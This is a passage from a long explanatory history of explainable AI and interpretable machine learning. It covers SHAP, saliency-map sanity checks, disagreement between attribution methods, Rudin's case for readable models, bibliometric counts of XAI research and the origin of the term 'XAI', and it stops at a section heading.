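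Lundberg and Lee's main result was a proof that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the case must have an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. They also showed that LIME and five other existing methods used the same kind of additive explanation, and that any of these not based on Shapley values must violate the first or third condition.

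The proof assumes that the prediction with only some features known is already defined, but it usually isn't. Most models cannot run with the applicant's debt left blank. SHAP instead averages the model's predictions over people with the same income as her. The data may include few such people, so practical versions often average over everyone's debts, as if debt were unrelated to income. Like the shuffling method from the 2000s, this creates impossible applicants, with debt payments far above their incomes.

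Computation is another difficulty, because ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes exact calculation as NP-hard, which means there is no known fast way to do it for every model. Lundberg and Lee's general version, Kernel SHAP, therefore tries a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, much as LIME does. A formula sets the weights, whereas LIME's depend on the user's choice of neighbourhood. With ten features, for example, a subset with one known feature gets 70 times the weight of a subset with five. Tree SHAP, a later version, uses the structure of decision trees to work faster, so the bank could apply it to its ensemble.

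### Heatmaps

For image classifiers, researchers often used heatmaps instead, also called saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it matters to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "husky" would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The software finds the gradients of all the pixels together by working backwards through the network from the output. This takes far less time than LIME, which needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. But a gradient describes only tiny changes. When a network is almost certain of its answer, these make almost no difference, so even pixels that the answer depends on can have gradients near zero. Maps of raw gradients also tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produces much cleaner pictures by discarding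 negative signals on the way back through the network.

### When a model needs an explanation

LIME and SHAP made explanations easy to produce, but did not settle when an explanation was needed or how to judge its quality. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that many systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested them enough in real use. Their examples include software that sorts mail by postcode and systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

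Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot completely state what they want from a model. A training algorithm optimises a formal objective, and if that objective leaves something out, the model can score perfectly and still be wrong. They give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. The pneumonia models of the 1990s had a similar fault. They predicted deaths under the usual care, but doctors needed to know what care to give.

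They distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. A bank that has lent to only 40 farmers can calculate how unreliable its estimate for farmers is, but not the effect of a kind of discrimination it has not thought of. An explanation may show a loan officer that something is missing, but only if she would recognise the problem when she saw it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that researchers judged interpretability by the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which would look like this at the bank:

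| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, on the real task | Loan officers try to catch the ensemble's errors with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Any people, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the ensemble will decide |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the branches in the surrogate tree |

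Application-grounded tests provide the best evidence and cost the most. Functionally grounded tests are quick, but they need earlier experiments with people to show that the quantity measured is related to understanding. For example, a tree with fewer branches is not easier to use if loan officers find the test at each branch meaningless. Under this classification, the husky study was human-grounded, and the check on whether LIME found the right ten features was functionally grounded. Neither shows that a doctor or loan officer would make better decisions with LIME.

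### The workshops and the 2017 debate

Researchers working on these questions had begun to meet regularly. Carvalho and colleagues list one workshop or session on interpretability in 2014, three in 2016, six in 2017 and eight in 2018, most of them at larger conferences. Their list omits at least two 2017 workshops at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine-learning conference: *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* and *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*.

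The first meeting on the list was about fairness and accountability as well as transparency, while the organisers of ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* wanted interpretable models that also predicted extremely well.

On 7 December 2017, NIPS held a symposium on interpretable machine learning in Long Beach, California. The proceedings list five organisers, including Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia project. They invited papers on models that were readable from the start, methods for explaining existing models, and arguments for or against interpretability. The symposium's web page describes its subjects, from deep learning to social science and AI ethics, as closely related but "often considered in isolation".

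One session was a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. The speakers included the three listed in the title of NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that it was not necessary, and Caruana argued that it was, according to a reader's comment under *now andy hear one* (2018), a statistician's blog post about the debate.

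In this account, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end. He compared models to drugs, which go through trials in stages and which doctors may prescribe without knowing how they work. Nobody knew how aspirin worked before 1970, but people took it anyway. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case, arguing that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testing has to be careful.

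LeCun's comparison with drugs helps his case less than it seems to, because it supports trials of what happens when people follow a model's advice, and few models went through one. In a randomised trial of the pneumonia model, doctors would have sent some asthmatics home on its advice, and the trial's monitors would have seen more of them die. The usual test in machine learning checks a model only against old records, which could not reveal this problem. A bank could run a trial by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects, though some of those loans would go bad. Even if the trial succeeded, a refused applicant would still not know why the bank had refused her.

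The blogger thought the need to interpret a model depended on how burdensome it was to collect new data. A program learning the board game Go can play as many practice games as necessary, so its designers don't need to interpret it. In his own fields, collecting new data placed a burden on science or on people, and he thought nobody could check whether a prediction made sense without being able to interpret the model.

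In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the symposium, Lipton (2017) criticised both camps. He had already complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. The title of the 2017 paper is a typical argument from researchers who want explanations for neural networks in medicine, but Lipton pointed out that few of them had asked doctors what they would accept. Teach and Shortliffe had asked doctors in 1981, but about expert systems.

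Some opponents argued that humans cannot really explain their own decisions either, yet we trust them. Lipton answered that nobody acts on this principle, since everyone asks other people for their reasons. Human explanations can be dishonest or incomplete, but they draw on knowledge of the world that the models lacked, such as a loan officer's understanding of what a loan is. If applicants want to be sure that whoever decides their case has this understanding, he argued, no explanation method could make a model trained only to predict repayment acceptable.

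### Heatmaps of random networks

Lipton had also observed that researchers sometimes offered an attractive picture as their only proof that a model was interpretable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test such pictures. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any heatmap that depends on what the network learned. They illustrated this with the function *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

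In one version of the test, the researchers randomised the network's layers cumulatively until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone. In a separate test, they compared the trained network with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a teapot might be labelled "husky".

Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation did not. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. These methods produced the cleanest pictures but were therefore among the least informative about the network. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture without identifying what it shows. Such a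 map of the misclassified husky would have traced the dog's outline even though the classifier was using the snow.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes this conclusion because the test's result depends on the images as well as the method. If a photograph contains one large object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The 2021 experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object the network was trained to name. Guided backpropagation did this, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Plain gradients passed too, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

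This reply partly supports guided backpropagation, but only for artificial images in which the correct map is known. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) draws lessons about method from episodes like this. By then researchers had repaired or replaced many of the faulty techniques, but they also needed to understand how the faults had gone unnoticed, and to make claims about networks that an experiment could refute.

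Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes to the answer. After the researchers randomised the weights, the new maps had a low correlation with the original ones, and the researchers concluded that the maps show what the model actually uses. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A method that scrambled the map every time a weight changed would also pass.

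### Disagreement between methods

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different weights and even different features. Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Making more copies reduces the problem, but somebody still has to choose the width of the neighbourhood.

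The choice of weights matters even without randomness. In the repayment example, LIME might give a weight of 1 to the real application, 0.5 to a copy with one feature hidden, and 0.0625 to a copy with both hidden. The best-fitting linear model would then have a baseline of 0.462, with +0.243 for income and −0.057 for debt. SHAP gave +0.225 and −0.075 from a baseline of 0.50. LIME's figures add up to 0.648, slightly short of the prediction of 0.65.

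Here the two methods agree about which feature matters more. Gradients and SHAP can disagree about that even on a model simple enough for anyone to read. Suppose a bank's scorecard gives three points for each year in the applicant's job and one point for each year at her address. The average applicant has spent four years in her job and two at her address. This applicant has also spent four years in her job, but twelve at her address. The gradients are 3 for her job and 1 for her address, so by that measure her job matters more. SHAP, assuming that the features are independent, multiplies each weight by her distance from the average. This gives 3 × (4 − 4) = 0 for her job and 1 × (12 − 2) = 10 for her address.

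Neither result is wrong. The gradients show what one more year would add, and SHAP shows why her score differs from the average. A bank that has to give her the "main reason" for its decision must first decide which of these it means, and it could pick whichever suits it without her being able to tell.

In a 2022 paper, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared several popular explanation methods on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, which the researchers called the disagreement problem. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between methods, so many relied on rules of thumb or on the method they liked best.

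Better software cannot remove all of these difficulties. Two models might each use income as their only feature, with an average prediction of 0.50 and a prediction of 0.65 for an applicant who earns 3,000. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference between her prediction and the average must give income +0.15 in both models. But if she earned 3,600, the prediction could rise to 0.70 in one model and fall to 0.60 in the other, so she cannot learn from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

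In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the prediction and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For flexible enough classes of model, such as neural networks, using these attributions to infer how a model responds to changes in a feature may be no better than guessing at random.

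The theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but a particular model may be smooth enough for them to be a good guide. It also does not make SHAP's numbers wrong as measures of what SHAP is defined to compute. But many people read an attribution as advice about what to change, and the theorem is a serious objection to that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. The applicant's bank could enter 3,600 and look at the result, which is how a counterfactual explanation works.

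### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thought much of this effort was misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining black boxes was likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She wanted inherently interpretable models used instead for decisions that seriously affect people.

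Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation with perfect fidelity to the black box would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. If one of the bank's decisions looks odd, a loan officer who relies on the surrogate tree has to consider that either the tree or the black box could be wrong.

The usual reply was that black boxes are more accurate, as in DARPA's "notional" graph. Rudin considered this a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful features, such as criminal records. Her example for the courts is a list of three rules that an algorithm found in the Broward County data. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can read it in a few seconds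 and object to it, for instance because it uses the defendant's sex.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a few errors do little harm, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. As a warning, it cites the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the government's air-quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. That case is mainly about secrecy, though, because a simple formula could have been just as wrong, and nobody outside the company could have checked it if it had been kept secret.

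A competition launched at the 2017 symposium became Rudin's favourite example. FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, organised the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and academics from several universities. Entrants received data on homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their houses. They had to build a complicated black box to predict who would repay, and then explain it.

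Rudin's team found that it did not need a black box, so it broke the rules and submitted a model that anyone could read. The model calculated a few partial scores for different aspects of an applicant's credit history and combined them into an overall risk. It was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried on the same data. FICO gave the team a special award, though not the main prize.

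Before the winners were announced, the audience had to imagine needing cancer surgery and choose between a human surgeon, who could explain everything about the procedure but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot, which could explain nothing but had only a 2% chance of doing so. Nearly everyone preferred the robot. Rudin objected that the choice assumed a trade-off between safety and explanation, since nobody had said why the robot had to be a black box.

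This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but one credit dataset cannot show that a readable model always exists. Caruana, whose additive models are among the best evidence for Rudin's view, did not go as far as she did. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, he wrote that the most accurate models usually are not very intelligible and that people often have to trade one quality for the other. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly argued that a model limited to five or ten features is no use for text, because the meaning is spread over too many words. If a black box is better at detecting a disease, a hospital that insists on a readable model will miss some patients. Defenders of readable models reply that the benefit also depends on what doctors do with the output, and doctors may ignore or misuse a prediction they cannot interpret.

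Photographs are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Her example is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training photographs, and shows the user which ones it matched. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, so they cannot be unrelated to it, as DARPA's woodpecker sentence could be. The user still has to guess what the matched parts have in common, which might be the colour of the feathers or only the light.

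*Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, a 2021 paper by Rudin and several colleagues, describes ten unsolved problems. One is to find the best small decision tree for a set of data, which is difficult because there are so many possible trees. Another is to describe the "Rashomon set", which is all the models that predict a given set of data about equally well. If that set is large, it is more likely to contain a model that people can read. A bank that wanted to know whether it needed a model made of 500 trees would have to search the set for a shorter list of rules, and most banks had no software to do this.

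## How large the growth was, when it began, and what could have caused it

By 2021, the literature on explanation had grown to thousands of papers. Several groups have tried to measure this growth by searching bibliographic databases for terms such as "explainable AI". Their totals range from about 1,500 papers to more than 18,000, and they place the start of the growth anywhere from 2000 to 2019. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their search terms.

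### The counts

*A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (Alonso and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the earliest and broadest searches. In October 2017, the team searched titles and keywords in Scopus, a large commercial database, for five families of words, including "interpretable", "understandable" and "explainable". The search returned 5,735 documents, but some had nothing to do with explaining AI, such as papers using the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which rates the quality of images.

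The team then narrowed the set to the 3,737 papers in computer science, mathematics and engineering since 2000. Of these, 1,054, or 28%, concerned fuzzy logic (Alonso and colleagues say about a third). Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. Under a fuzzy version of the bank's loan policy, a debt burden of 38% might count as "high" to a degree of 0.7, whereas the original rule treats everything up to 40% as acceptable. Fuzzy rules can be close to ordinary language, and researchers had studied how to keep them readable since 1999. These researchers had little contact with others working on explanation. When the team mapped which authors other papers tended to cite together, the fuzzy-logic authors formed two tight clusters apart from the rest.

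In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) searched the same database for only three terms: "XAI", "explainable artificial intelligence" and "interpretable artificial intelligence". The scale on their chart of yearly results from 2012 to 2019 goes up to only 200 papers. None of the three terms includes "machine learning", so the search could easily miss papers by statisticians and machine-learning researchers who called their subject interpretable machine learning.

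Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to reduce this dependence on labels. He began with 3,101 papers that each matched at least two of 20 keywords. He then added papers from other researchers' lists, and papers that cited or were cited by those in the collection. After removing errors, he had 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022. Following citations can find work that uses other terms, but Jacovi warns that his collection still favours computer science and influential papers.

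Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these counts in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers from the previous decade in Scopus, including preprints but excluding reviews. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept only 1,521 papers from OpenAlex, a free database. Their original search returned exactly 3,000, which looks more like a download limit than the size of the literature. They also cite counts of 4,781 papers in Scopus and 13,961 in Web of Science.

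*Security and Privacy in Explainable AI* (Matos, Lousã and Morais, 2025) gives exact figures for each year from 2010 to 2025, but only for papers that also mention security or privacy.

| Study | Database and date | Search terms | Papers | Start of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues | Scopus, October 2017 | Five families of words | 5,735 | 2000 |
| Molnar and colleagues | Web of Science and Google, August 2020 | "Interpretable machine learning", "explainable AI" | Chart only | About 2015 |
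| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Scopus, December 2019 | Three terms containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | Chart only | 2017 |
| Matos and colleagues | The Lens, December 2025 | Four terms, plus security or privacy | 8,099 | 2018 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex, to 2025 | "XAI", "explainability" and similar terms | 1,521 | 2019 |
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar, December 2022 | 20 keywords, plus citations | 5,199 | Outside computer science, spikes in 2016, 2018 and 2021 |
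| Suh and colleagues | Scopus, last decade | Four families of words next to "AI" or "machine learning", or "XAI" | 18,254 | – |

These totals count papers that use certain words, whatever the quality of the research. Suh and colleagues looked for papers that had tested an explanation method on people and found 128, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because their search for human testing covered phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" in titles and abstracts but not the common term "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested with users. Even at that rate, most of the growth was in papers that proposed or applied explanations without checking whether anyone understood them.

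### Growth by year

Stanford HAI counted papers on transparency and explainability at six leading AI conferences for the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), its annual collection of AI statistics. These counts can be compared with the yearly figures from Matos and colleagues.

| Year | Papers on explanation that mention security or privacy | Papers on transparency and explainability at six conferences |
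|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | |
| 2013 | 9 | |
| 2014 | 9 | |
| 2015 | 14 | |
| 2016 | 15 | |
| 2017 | 23 | |
| 2018 | 73 | |
| 2019 | 143 | |
| 2020 | 323 | 134 |
| 2021 | 648 | 189 |
| 2022 | 939 | 231 |
| 2023 | 995 | 393 |
| 2024 | 1,530 | 355 |
| 2025 | 3,367 | 405 |

The middle column alone supports several starting dates. The count tripled in 2013, but only from three papers to nine. It tripled again in 2018, from a base large enough to make the increase meaningful, and first passed 100 in 2019. The largest absolute increase came in 2025.

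Part of that last jump may be spurious. One of the search terms was "XAI", and since 2023 xAI has been the name of Elon Musk's AI company. A paper that names xAI as the maker of a chatbot and discusses users' privacy could match the search without being about explainable AI. Matos and colleagues did not check the papers by hand, so the size of this error is unknown.

### Why the starting date varies

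Keyword counts miss research that used other names. Craven and Shavlik's work on TREPAN in the 1990s was about explaining a black box, but a search for "explainable AI" would not find it because they called it extracting trees from trained networks.

Counts also rise when researchers relabel what they already do. Suppose 100 papers a year are about readable models. If five use the phrase "interpretable machine learning" in 2015 and 60 use it in 2020, a search for the phrase finds twelve times as many papers, although the amount of research is the same. Some relabelling did take place. Francisco Herrera of the University of Granada was the leading author in Alonso and colleagues' count, largely because of his work on fuzzy systems. In 2019 he was a co-author of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey, which has "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)" in its title.

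The broad search by Alonso and colleagues is less affected by this problem because words such as "interpretable" and "understandable" were in use long before "XAI". It shows significant growth from 2000, but it counts so much other material that it can't show when researchers became interested in explaining black boxes.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) measured how often words containing "explain" appeared in the proceedings of conferences on neural networks, language, computer vision and cognitive science from 2007 to 2016. At NIPS, the frequency rose slightly in 2016, after an earlier bump in 2008. Words related to "interpret" and "comprehend" followed a similar pattern. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a general surge before 2017. "Explain" also appears in sentences such as "we explain our notation below", so a few dozen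 papers about explaining models could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary uses.

Molnar and colleagues based their date of about 2015 partly on Google searches. Google reports search interest relative to the busiest period on the chart, so a rise from almost nothing can be visible long before many people are searching. The full phrases they used are fairly specific, unlike "XAI" on its own, which Jacovi notes also appears in research with other meanings. Their other evidence is also hard to interpret, because the text describes a chart of papers published while the chart's caption describes a count of citations.

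The narrower terms became common between 2015 and 2018, and the yearly counts then rose quickly, though none of the datasets shows a sudden beginning. The number of workshops also increased over the same years.

### Growth compared with AI research as a whole

All AI research was growing in these years, so a rising count does not by itself show rising interest in explanation. Stanford HAI estimates that AI publications in computer science increased from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Dividing the papers counted by Matos and colleagues by these totals gives a rough share for each year:

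2013: 9 / 102,000 = 0.009%

2024: 1,530 / 258,000 = 0.59%

The share was about 67 times as high in 2024 as in 2013, but that estimate is fragile because the 2013 count was only nine papers. Starting from 2016 gives a more cautious estimate. The count rose 102-fold between 2016 and 2024, from 15 papers to 1,530. AI publications grew about 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, and probably by less than that from 2016, so the share probably rose at least 40-fold (102 / 2.5) after 2016.

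The two figures come from different databases, and the numerator covers only papers that mention security or privacy. If such mentions became more common, the estimate is too high. Machine learning may also have grown faster than AI in general. But even if the number of machine-learning papers had increased tenfold after 2016, the share would still have risen about tenfold. The growth of AI research can explain only a small part of the increase.

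Explainable AI had become an established subject, but it was still a small part of AI research. If annual AI output stayed between 102,000 and 258,000 publications, a decade's output was between 1.02 million and 2.58 million. The 18,254 papers found by Suh and colleagues would be between 0.7% and 1.8% of that.

At the leading conferences, however, explainability's share of research appears to have hardly changed since about 2020. Papers on transparency and explainability tripled there between 2020 and 2025, from 134 to 405, but papers on all aspects of responsible AI, which also include fairness, privacy and safety, rose at about the same rate, from 489 to 1,521. Explainability made up about 27% of them in both years. Stanford HAI also reports that responsible AI has remained at around 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences since 2019.

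The broader count grew tenfold over the same five years, so most of that growth must have happened elsewhere. The journals with the most papers in Matos and colleagues' data suggest where: *Scientific Reports* (606), *Sensors* (359), *PLOS ONE* (151) and *Diagnostics* (146). The search probably over-represents medical papers, because they often discuss patients' privacy. But Jacovi, who did not require papers to mention privacy, also found exponential growth in medicine, with large jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

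### Reasons given in introductions

Researchers usually open papers on explanation by saying why the subject matters. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention medicine, autonomous vehicles, security and finance, and connect the rise in publications to governments' research agendas. Molnar and colleagues write that regulation such as the GDPR, together with the need for trust and fairness, had started a discussion about interpretability. Shrinivasa and colleagues attribute most of the growth to the use of AI in essential applications.

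These statements show which reasons authors expected readers and reviewers to accept, but they are weak evidence of why the research took place. An author can choose a method because it is easy to use and then cite the GDPR in the first paragraph. Alonso and colleagues open with the GDPR, DARPA's programme and a 2017 statement of principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, but the papers they count go back to 2000, so none of the three can have motivated most of that work.

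A better test is to compare when and where the growth occurred with what each proposed cause would predict. Timing is difficult to use because so many possible causes arrived together. In 2016, the EU adopted the GDPR, ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, DARPA called for proposals and the Washington researchers released LIME. SHAP followed in 2017, and the GDPR took effect in 2018. Research also takes time to publish, so a paper from 2018 could be a response to any of these. Where the growth occurred, which subjects it covered and what happened later are more useful evidence than timing.

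### Deep learning

If the spread of opaque neural networks caused the growth, the number of papers on explanation should have risen after 2012, in every region and especially in fields that work with images. It should also have kept rising for as long as neural networks were spreading.

The papers' subjects fit this prediction well. Matos and colleagues found a large group of papers on medical imaging, with keywords such as "deep learning", "MRI" and "breast cancer". Deep learning may also be the best explanation for the spike that Jacovi found outside computer science in 2016, because most papers published that year must have been started before the GDPR, the COMPAS article or DARPA's call. But the numbers were small, so a few extra papers could have produced a large percentage increase.

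The delay is harder to explain. In the security and privacy data, the count was 3 in 2012 and only 15 in 2016. Some delay is plausible, since hospitals and companies had to adopt the networks before anyone there needed to explain them. Deep learning could therefore explain the long rise without explaining the sharp change around 2018. People also wanted to explain other kinds of models. The papers on detecting network intrusions often used SHAP with XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees like the bank's.

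### Deployment failures

If failures in courts, schools and hospitals drove the research, it should have grown most in those areas, and more failures should have led to more papers.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The number of papers on explanation grew much earlier, increasing 28-fold between 2017 and 2021 in Matos and colleagues' data. The database depends on media reports and launched only in 2020, so its early figures may be incomplete. A few famous cases could also have had more influence than the total number of incidents.

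The best-known cases were about criminal justice and employment, but the applied papers were mostly about health and sensors. Citations also suggest that legal scholarship had limited influence. According to Jacovi, one article, "Accountable Algorithms", received 44% of the citations from computer-science papers on explanation to law papers. His subject categories call for some caution because they come from Semantic Scholar, which classifies a well-known defence of COMPAS as psychology.

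Companies' stated concerns did not rise with the number of papers either. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations that considered explainability a relevant risk fell from 40% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, the year in which Matos and colleagues' count more than doubled. Two years of one survey can't show a trend, but they don't support the idea that growing concern among businesses caused that year's increase. The failures probably mattered more as examples that researchers could use to explain why the subject was important.

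### DARPA's money

If DARPA's funding caused the growth, papers should have started to appear in 2017 or 2018, mainly from its teams in the United States, and the increase should have slowed after the programme ended in 2021.

The programme's timing fits the start of the growth. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that interest spread in 2017, the year the teams began work, and the other yearly count tripled in 2018. The programme was also large enough to matter at first. If each of the eleven development teams had published ten papers a year, together they would have produced 110 a year, a substantial number compared with a chart whose scale ends at 200.

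The later years fit the DARPA explanation less well. In Matos and colleagues' data, the number of papers rose by only 6% in 2023, which could partly reflect the end of DARPA's contracts, but it then rose by 54% in 2024 and 120% in 2025. The 8,099 papers also had 35,922 different authors, far too many to have depended on one programme, and appeared in 2,669 journals and proceedings.

The United States already led the world in publications on interpretability before DARPA's programme began to produce results, so its high position afterwards does not show that the programme was the cause. DARPA may have influenced vocabulary more than the amount of research. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, developed their definition of explainable AI from one by Gunning, the programme's manager.

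### The GDPR

If the GDPR, a European law, caused the growth in explainability research, that research should have grown more in Europe than elsewhere after 2016, particularly research on decisions about credit, jobs and benefits.

Testing whether the GDPR contributed to the growth requires comparing growth rates in Europe and the United States. Suppose each published 40 papers in 2015, and in 2019 Europe published 200 and the United States 120. Growth at the American rate would have given Europe 120 papers, so the GDPR could account for at most the other 80. If both had reached 200, the European increase would be no evidence that the law had an effect.

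None of these studies gives yearly counts of explanation papers by country, so their data can't be used to make that comparison. The available totals don't suggest a European surge. Shrinivasa and colleagues list the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany as the largest contributors, while the Web of Science study they cite puts the United States and China first. Stanford HAI's country figures cover all responsible-AI papers at the six conferences. In 2025, China had 812, the United States 394, the United Kingdom 103 and Germany 68. European output grew until 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025.

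Even a high European share would be ambiguous, because European countries already dominated research on interpretable fuzzy systems. They held the top five places by citations in Alonso and colleagues' ranking for that subject, and most of the papers predate the GDPR.

The GDPR could still have had an effect in other ways. American researchers also had reason to respond to it, because it covers foreign companies. Goodman and Flaxman's article on the right to explanation was one of the most cited papers in part of Jacovi's collection, although Semantic Scholar had filed it under mathematics. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 60% of organisations said in 2025 that the GDPR influenced their decisions about responsible AI, more than named any other regulation or standard. This is good evidence that the law affected company practice, but it does not show that the law produced more research.

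### Ready-made software

LIME and SHAP let someone with a trained model produce an explanation with a few lines of code. If this drove the growth, the growth should have come after 2016 or 2017, spread across many subjects and countries, relied on a few popular tools, and continued regardless of any particular law or grant.

The availability of ready-made methods such as LIME and SHAP fits the later growth better than the other possible causes do. The LIME and SHAP papers were the two computer-science papers cited most often in Jacovi's computer-science collection, and SHAP was common enough to appear as a keyword in Matos and colleagues' map. Much of the increase was in applied journals, where researchers could add an explanation to a study of tumours or sensor readings without inventing a method. The growth also occurred in places that had neither a strict law nor a large defence programme.

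Software alone cannot have caused the growth, though. "An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory" (2010), which is on Jacovi's list of influential papers, used Shapley values years before SHAP. TREPAN had worked with almost any model since the 1990s. Neither led to a comparable increase, perhaps because they were harder to use, or perhaps because fewer people then had black boxes they needed to explain.

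Popular tools could be as much a result of the growth as a cause of it. A researcher who has already decided to explain a model will cite LIME or SHAP because they are the standard methods, and would have used something else without them. Citation counts do not separate such researchers from those who wrote about explanation only because the software was available.

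## How explainable AI and interpretable machine learning came to mean the same thing

The search terms in these counts varied so much partly because the subject has two names. "Explainable AI" came from researchers who wrote rules for AI systems and wanted the systems to produce explanations of their behaviour. "Interpretable machine learning" came from researchers who fitted models to data and wanted to understand the result. By 2017 some people already used the names interchangeably. Many surveys now do so explicitly, although some researchers still insist on a difference.

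### The soldiers in Full Spectrum Command

The abbreviation XAI first referred to part of a computer game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game that the University of Southern California and Quicksilver Software developed for the US Army. The player is a captain commanding about 120 soldiers against insurgents in a town. Before a mission, the player gives each platoon a task, such as clearing a building, and the program divides the task among smaller units. One squad surrounds the building while others enter, and teams of four clear it room by room. Soldiers also take cover or return fire without orders.

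The program breaks the captain's order down several times before a soldier enters a room, so the player may not see how the order led to the action. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would think their orders had no effect, or would blame the program when their own plans failed. They therefore let the player replay the battle after each mission, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing. A set of rules also picked out key events and marked them on a timeline.

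They called this feature "Explainable AI (XAI)". Their inspirations included a program that let simulated pilots justify their actions, MYCIN, and the Explainable Expert System, by Swartout and two colleagues. People working on expert systems had therefore used the word "explainable" before the abbreviation XAI existed. The game's AI was much like an expert system. Its developers had written the soldiers' tasks by hand, generally following Army doctrine, so there was no trained model to explain.

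Researchers at the university kept the name "explainable artificial intelligence" for later work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes a tool that answers questions about the characters in a tactical simulation, and the researchers' efforts to combine it with an automated tutor. According to a count by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, interest in the term did not spread until 2017.

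### "Interpretable" in machine learning

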